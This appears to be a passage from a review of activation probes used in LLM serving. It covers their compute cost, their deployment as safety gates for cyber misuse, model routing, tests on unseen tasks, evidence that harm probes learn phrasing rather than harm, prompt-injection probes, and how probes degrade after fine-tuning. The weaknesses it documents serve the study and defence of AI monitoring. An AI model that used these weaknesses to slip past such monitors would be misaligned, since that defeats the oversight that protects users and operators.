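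Servers process many requests together in a batch, so the software has to find each request's last token within the batch. Servers also often split long prompts into pieces, and a pooling probe then has to carry its running sum or maximum from one piece to the next. The arithmetic is still small, since a one-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 690,000 operations to score 64 requests.

Pausing generation to run the probe is a greater risk. If a server generates a token for every request in the batch every 10 ms, stopping for 4 ms at each step to score new requests would cut its output by 29%. The server can avoid these pauses by scoring on the GPU or by letting the GPU keep working while the CPU scores, as Yan and colleagues do with their length probe.

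Prefix caching, which reuses the keys and values of a shared opening, reduces the computation wasted by escalation. If both models have already cached 800 of the 1,000 prompt tokens, escalating wastes 3.2 trillion operations instead of 16 trillion. A last-token probe still works because the server must reprocess at least the last token to get the probabilities for the first word of the answer. With a pooling probe, the operator has to discard the stored results for the cached tokens whenever it retrains the probe.

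Routing can also lose the benefit of a cache. In a long conversation, the model that wrote the earlier answers may still have the conversation cached, but a model brought in later has to process all of it. For a 20,000-token conversation, this takes the 32-billion-parameter model about 1,300 trillion operations, compared with 64 trillion for a new 1,000-token message alone. A router should account for this extra computation before switching models mid-conversation.

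An external encoder needs no changes to the answering model's software, but the operator has to run the encoder or pay for a service that returns its hidden states. Milios and Pal use API prices to estimate what a prefill might cost, but an operator could not get the hidden states from an ordinary text API.

None of these delay figures measures how many fewer requests a busy server could handle with a probe. The closest evidence is from Yan and colleagues, who found that updating length predictions during decoding made the average response 9% slower, but a pre-generation probe runs only once per request. An operator would have to run its own server at normal load with and without the probe to measure the loss in throughput.

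## Do these systems hold up on real traffic?

The most direct evidence comes from live use, where a probe acts on real requests. The next most direct comes from shadow deployment. Researchers without access to live traffic can replay recorded conversations or test a probe on a benchmark it wasn't trained on.

An operator running a probe on live traffic can measure how many requests it flags and how long it takes, but not how many harmful requests it misses, because nobody labels the requests that pass. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, reviewers would have to read 10 million requests to find 100 harmful ones. A benchmark has a label for every question, so it can be used to measure the rates of both misses and false alarms, but no group of users would send that mix of questions.

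| Use | Strongest evidence so far | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gating | Live use at large AI companies | Share of harmful requests missed in service |
| Routing | Benchmarks kept out of training, and recorded chats for length prediction | Accuracy and savings with real users |
| Abstention | Question sets on subjects absent from training | Correct answers lost with real users |

### Safety probes in service

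Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic ran its probe in a shadow deployment in December 2025. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, lists cascades that start with a probe as deployed at both companies. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes a similar system that guards Claude Opus 5 against cyber misuse. In that system, a probe screens the hidden states for all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a language model trained as a classifier. OpenAI uses activation classifiers to monitor the hidden states of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra while the models run.

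These deployments are good evidence that probes use little enough compute to run on every request, but weaker evidence that they are accurate. The published error rates for Gemini come from test sets, and the shadow deployment measured how much traffic Anthropic's system would have refused, not how much harmful traffic it would have missed. The Gemini probes are the best evidence for pre-generation probes, because the probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic also runs on the answer.

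Model routing can be used for safety as well as to reduce cost, by sending flagged requests to another model instead of refusing them. According to Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 falls back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 when cybersecurity classifiers detect cyber use, so it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. The fallback would work the same way with a classifier that reads only text, so it isn't evidence for hidden-state probes.

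*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe reads every token of the prompt and the answer, and updates a small memory at each one. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled passages from AI agent sessions. Each request, action or explanation has its own label, so the probe can learn to lower its score again when the model refuses.

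With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in sessions kept out of training, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. However, language models produced all the training labels, and an automated attacker generated many of the sessions, which may differ from real misuse.

Alfano and colleagues also measured a busy server with 64 concurrent users and found that its output fell by 0.6% when the probe ran on an additional GPU. This figure excludes the additional GPU, which would increase the number of GPUs on an eight-GPU server by 12.5% unless several servers shared it.

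### Routers on unfamiliar questions

The hidden-state routers described earlier have only benchmark results, so the most informative tests use questions unlike those in the training data. Varshney and colleagues ran two such tests with their mixed pool of nine models. In one, they trained the router on science, mathematics and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro and tested it on 3,503 humanities and social science questions. In the other, they removed Humanity's Last Exam from the training data and tested the router on 1,225 of its questions.

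The table compares each result with the accuracy of the same kind of router trained on the full mix. All the routers except the one in the first row take only text as input.

| Router | Humanities and social sciences: full training / science only | Humanity's Last Exam: full training / exam removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 88.9% / 88.2% | 44.3% / 32.9% |
| Graph-based | 91.3% / 85.6% | 50.0% / 32.9% |
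| One network for all models | 88.5% / 87.2% | 42.9% / 30.9% |
| One network per model | 86.9% / 86.5% | 39.0% / 12.8% |
| Matrix factorisation | 86.0% / 81.9% | 41.6% / 19.0% |
| Most similar past questions | 85.8% / 85.4% | 29.8% / 23.4% |

The hidden-state router lost 0.74 points when the subject changed. Two of the text routers lost less, 0.40 and 0.43 points, although Varshney and colleagues call the hidden-state router's loss the smallest of any router. But the hidden-state router had the highest accuracy after the change. The test is fairly easy because all the questions come from one benchmark and have the same multiple-choice format. Part of the loss may come from having less training data, since the science questions make up only about two-fifths of the full training set.

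Removing Humanity's Last Exam lowered the hidden-state router's accuracy by 11.4 points, or about a quarter of its correct answers. It still ranked questions better than the text routers did, with a mean AUROC of 0.637 compared with at most 0.554, but the graph-based text router reached the same accuracy. A likely reason is that AUROC measures how well scores rank different questions for one model, while routing depends on comparing different models on the same question. A probe's scores can separate the hardest exam questions from the rest without showing which model is most likely to answer them correctly.

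Milios and Pal tested their whole router, including its success and length probes, on benchmarks it had not seen. They trained both kinds of probe on other datasets from the same broad domain (programming, or mathematics and knowledge) and used no labels from the new benchmark. The table shows the cost saved at equal accuracy, compared with pricing by median length on the new benchmark itself.

| New benchmark | Router trained on that benchmark | Transferred router | Transferred success probes with median prices |
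|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 27.8% | 26.0% | −9.4% |
| APPS | 16.8% | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 23.4% | 26.6% | 1.1% |
| AIME | 14.9% | 14.3% | −1.7% |
| SuperGPQA | 33.0% | 22.5% | −11.2% |
| Omni-MATH (500 problems) | 17.8% | 4.0% | −23.4% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 23.5% | −3.4% | −21.0% |

On the first four benchmarks, the transferred router kept nearly all of its saving or increased it. The increases may come from the extra training problems in the other datasets. On SuperGPQA it kept about two-thirds of its saving, and on the last two benchmarks it kept little or none. The last column shows that most of the benefit depends on the length probe. Milios and Pal found that the relation between difficulty and length changes across benchmarks, while the relation between the scout's hidden states and length carries over to more of them.

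This tests the router on new questions but not on new models. The five candidate models were the same throughout, so the router already had information about how long each one's responses tend to be.

Milios and Pal also built a mixture of all nine of their benchmarks, with 150 test problems from each. Pricing each candidate at its median length within a query's benchmark cost 12.2% less than using one median for everything. A single length probe, which did not know the benchmark, cost 31.8% less. Its saving beyond benchmark identity is therefore

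1 − (1 − 0.318)/(1 − 0.122) = 0.22

or 22%. This is strong evidence that the length probe does more than recognise the benchmark. It even saved 9.9% compared with a router that knew the benchmark and estimated length from predicted success. But equal shares of nine demanding benchmarks are a poor model of user traffic. An operator whose users mostly send short, easy requests could save much less, because a cheap model would already handle most of them.

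### Why hidden states help with unseen tasks

Torti and colleagues built a simple router that bases each decision on the 100 most similar past prompts. When a whole family of tasks, such as school mathematics, is missing from the training data, the router does better if it finds those prompts using hidden states rather than text embeddings. The difference arises because the two methods select different past prompts.

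Text embeddings work well when the training data includes the prompt's own family. In that case, 95.5% of the 100 most similar prompts on RouterBench come from that family, as do 97.3% on SPROUT. When the family is missing, most of the similar prompts come from one other family that is close in topic or wording. The results from that family are rarely the best predictor of which model to use.

Searching with hidden states still draws most of the similar prompts from one family, an average of 73% on RouterBench and 92% on SPROUT, but that family tends to be more useful. A text-embedding model learns to place texts with similar meanings close together, whereas a chat model uses its last hidden state to begin its answer. This may be why hidden states are better at matching prompts that need the same form of answer, either a choice between options or free text. The share of matches with the same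 form rose from 76% to 99.9% on RouterBench and from 59% to 90% on SPROUT.

Torti and colleagues checked this explanation by limiting the text search to prompts with the same form of answer. This recovered about 92% of the hidden states' advantage on RouterBench but only 27% on SPROUT, where much of the advantage remains unexplained.

They also swapped the two estimates that the router uses. The scores below again combine accuracy with a cost penalty.

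| Success estimated from | Cost estimated from | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | Text embeddings | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Hidden states | Text embeddings | 0.675 | 0.771 |
| Text embeddings | Hidden states | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Hidden states | Hidden states | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| One fixed model | – | 0.662 | 0.758 |

Most of the gain comes from better cost estimates on RouterBench and from better estimates of success on SPROUT. The RouterBench result fits the explanation based on answer form, since a one-letter choice costs less to generate than a worked solution.

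Text embeddings can also do better with a different routing rule. Torti and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate p(f | x), the degree to which a prompt x resembles each training family f, and scored each model m by

u(x, m) = Σ_f p(f | x)·(r_fm − λ·c_fm)

where r_fm and c_fm are the model's average success and cost on that family. This spreads the decision over several families instead of relying on the nearest one. With text embeddings, the rule scored 0.701 on RouterBench, equal to the hidden-state search, and 0.760 on SPROUT. With hidden states, it scored 0.716 and 0.777.

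None of the routers beat the best single model on unseen families when cost was ignored. These methods may therefore lower an operator's costs on new kinds of task, but there is no evidence yet that they improve accuracy. The comparison covers only one text encoder and one hidden-state encoder, so other pairs might give different results.

### Harm or phrasing?

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious prompts learn the prompts' wording rather than their harmfulness. They trained classifiers on the last prompt token's hidden state in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined harmless Alpaca instructions with harmful requests from one other dataset, using at most 500 prompts from each.

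On new prompts from the same two datasets, the classifiers were right at least 98.8% of the time. On harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, which they had not seen, they caught only 0% to 43%. To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues ran four further tests:

- **Counting words.** A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases had an accuracy of 84% to 100% on prompts from its own training datasets, and usually above 95%.
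- **Removing the harm.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful content and kept the sentence structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. Hidden-state classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts.
- **Changing the wording.** GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts. The classifiers flagged at most 17% of the new versions.
- **Alarming words.** The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

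The second and third tests are the most convincing, because the prompts were harmless in both and only the phrasing changed. The word-counting result shows that the original test was too easy, but it is weaker evidence because a probe and a word counter can pass an easy test for different reasons. The low detection rates on new datasets may come partly from the threshold. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, and other studies have found that a probe can still rank prompts fairly well after its threshold has stopped working.

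Hidden states could still contain a signal for harm despite these results. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether a request was safe, the models labelled at least 96.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench as unsafe. The classifiers' training data contained few harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones, so training put little pressure on them to learn that distinction.

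Later work supports the view that training data is a large part of the problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, repeatedly training on 17 datasets and testing on the one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 in an ordinary test. Across four models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. These losses are serious, but much smaller than the near-total failures that Wang and colleagues saw with a single source of harmful prompts.

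Fomin's probes had a shortcut available too. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the dataset was enough to know the label, and a separate classifier could identify the dataset 96.6% of the time. To find such shortcuts, Fomin broke the hidden states into more interpretable features and measured how far each feature's weight w_j depended on a single dataset:

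r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j^(−i) is the weight after removing dataset i. If a weight of 2 falls to 0.2 without one dataset, r_j is 0.1, and the feature is probably a shortcut. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts. However, David and Fomin note that these shortcuts did not cause the loss on new datasets, and standard methods for reducing dependence on them did not close the gap.

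Better training examples helped more. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes that check what an AI agent reads for hidden instructions. Text lengths and position in the conversation were enough to pass the standard test, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data, such as the same conversation without the injection, reduced false alarms in six models. The rate fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on conversations without an injection, and from 92–98% to 3–16% on harmless text that looked like an injection.

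In applications included in the training data, the probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, with its threshold set on normal traffic. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the detection rate depended on the model and on how the researchers set the threshold. The same examples also improved a filter that reads only text.

Some probes pass tests for simple dependence on words. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), replacing words with synonyms lowered AUROC by only 0.7 points, although just 820 of 4,000 prompts had a suitable rewrite. The probes also beat a word-based baseline by at least 10 points in most comparisons. David and Fomin's better ranking with meaningless labels can't come from alarming words in the instruction either, but they don't claim that their probe recognises harmfulness itself.

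*Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that public safety datasets contain far more openly alarming words than realistic harmful requests do, and that many of their prompts repeat the same intent in almost the same context. A probe can therefore do well on several of these datasets and still miss calmly worded harmful requests from real users. Some of these classifiers also still fail against determined attackers.

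### Keeping a probe working

A probe's weights are fitted to the hidden states of one version of one model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the last prompt token of two small chat models, updated the models in up to 12 ways and applied the old probes unchanged. Some updates quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits, and others fine-tuned it with LoRA.

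| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 to −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantised model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

An operator can therefore usually keep a probe after quantising a model, but should retest it after any fine-tuning. The risk depends on the probe's task. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 36% of those for harmful requests and 8% of those that separate unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe. AUROC again understates the damage. For harmful requests, AUROC fell by a median of 0.024, but the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

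An update usually preserves the signal but slightly changes its direction. Retraining probes on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also realigned the new hidden states with the old ones, which needs no labels, and this repaired all 111 outdated probes in the repair test. Realignment requires the architecture to stay the same. If a new generation of a model has a different number of layers or longer hidden states, the operator has to train a new probe.

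The work needed to update a probe's training data for a new model depends on what the probe predicts. Labels that mark requests as harmful describe the prompts, so the operator can keep them and only has to run the saved prompts through the new model. Labels that mark answers as correct become outdated because the new model will get different questions right. The operator has to generate and grade new answers, although a simple probe may need only a few hundred.

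A router with a separate encoder avoids part of this work, because updating an answering model changes the success and length labels but not the encoder's hidden states. Milios and Pal added one model at a time to their router, using only 10 labelled problems for each. They fitted two numbers per probe and relied on the predictions for the other candidates. The router saved 19% to 27% on four datasets and 10% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Changes can also happen without an announced update. The length of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers varied significantly between hosting companies, so Milios and Pal used only one host for it. They also note that prices can change within days.

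The chat template matters because it determines which token comes last. In Fomin's tests, a probe at the last template token caught 65% of HarmBench's harmful requests, compared with 43% at the last token of the user's message. On LLMail, a set of prompt injections, the rates were 29% at the template token and 71% at the user's last token. An operator that changes the template should therefore compare token positions again, on more than one kind of request.

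The code that connects probes to the serving software needs maintenance too. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes inside vLLM, a widely used serving engine. The library depends on undocumented parts of vLLM, so it supports only one tested minor version and checks the version when it runs. Without such checks, a probe could read the wrong numbers without anyone noticing. In vLLM's version of Llama, for example, each layer returns two vectors, and the hidden state is their sum. Code that copies only the first vector gets the output of one component instead of the hidden state, but the probe still produces a score.

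Khatri's library also lets the operator choose what happens when a probe fails or takes too long. The system can continue the answer, which suits a probe that only monitors quality, or stop it, which suits a safety gate. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model usually produces at least one more token after a stop. A gate that must block an answer completely has to hold back any extra tokens.

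Even a correctly retrained probe needs a new threshold. The operator can set a provisional threshold using recent harmless traffic and run the new probe alongside the old one without acting on the new probe's output. If the new probe flags a very different share of requests than the old one, reviewers can read the cases where the two disagree before the new probe takes effect.
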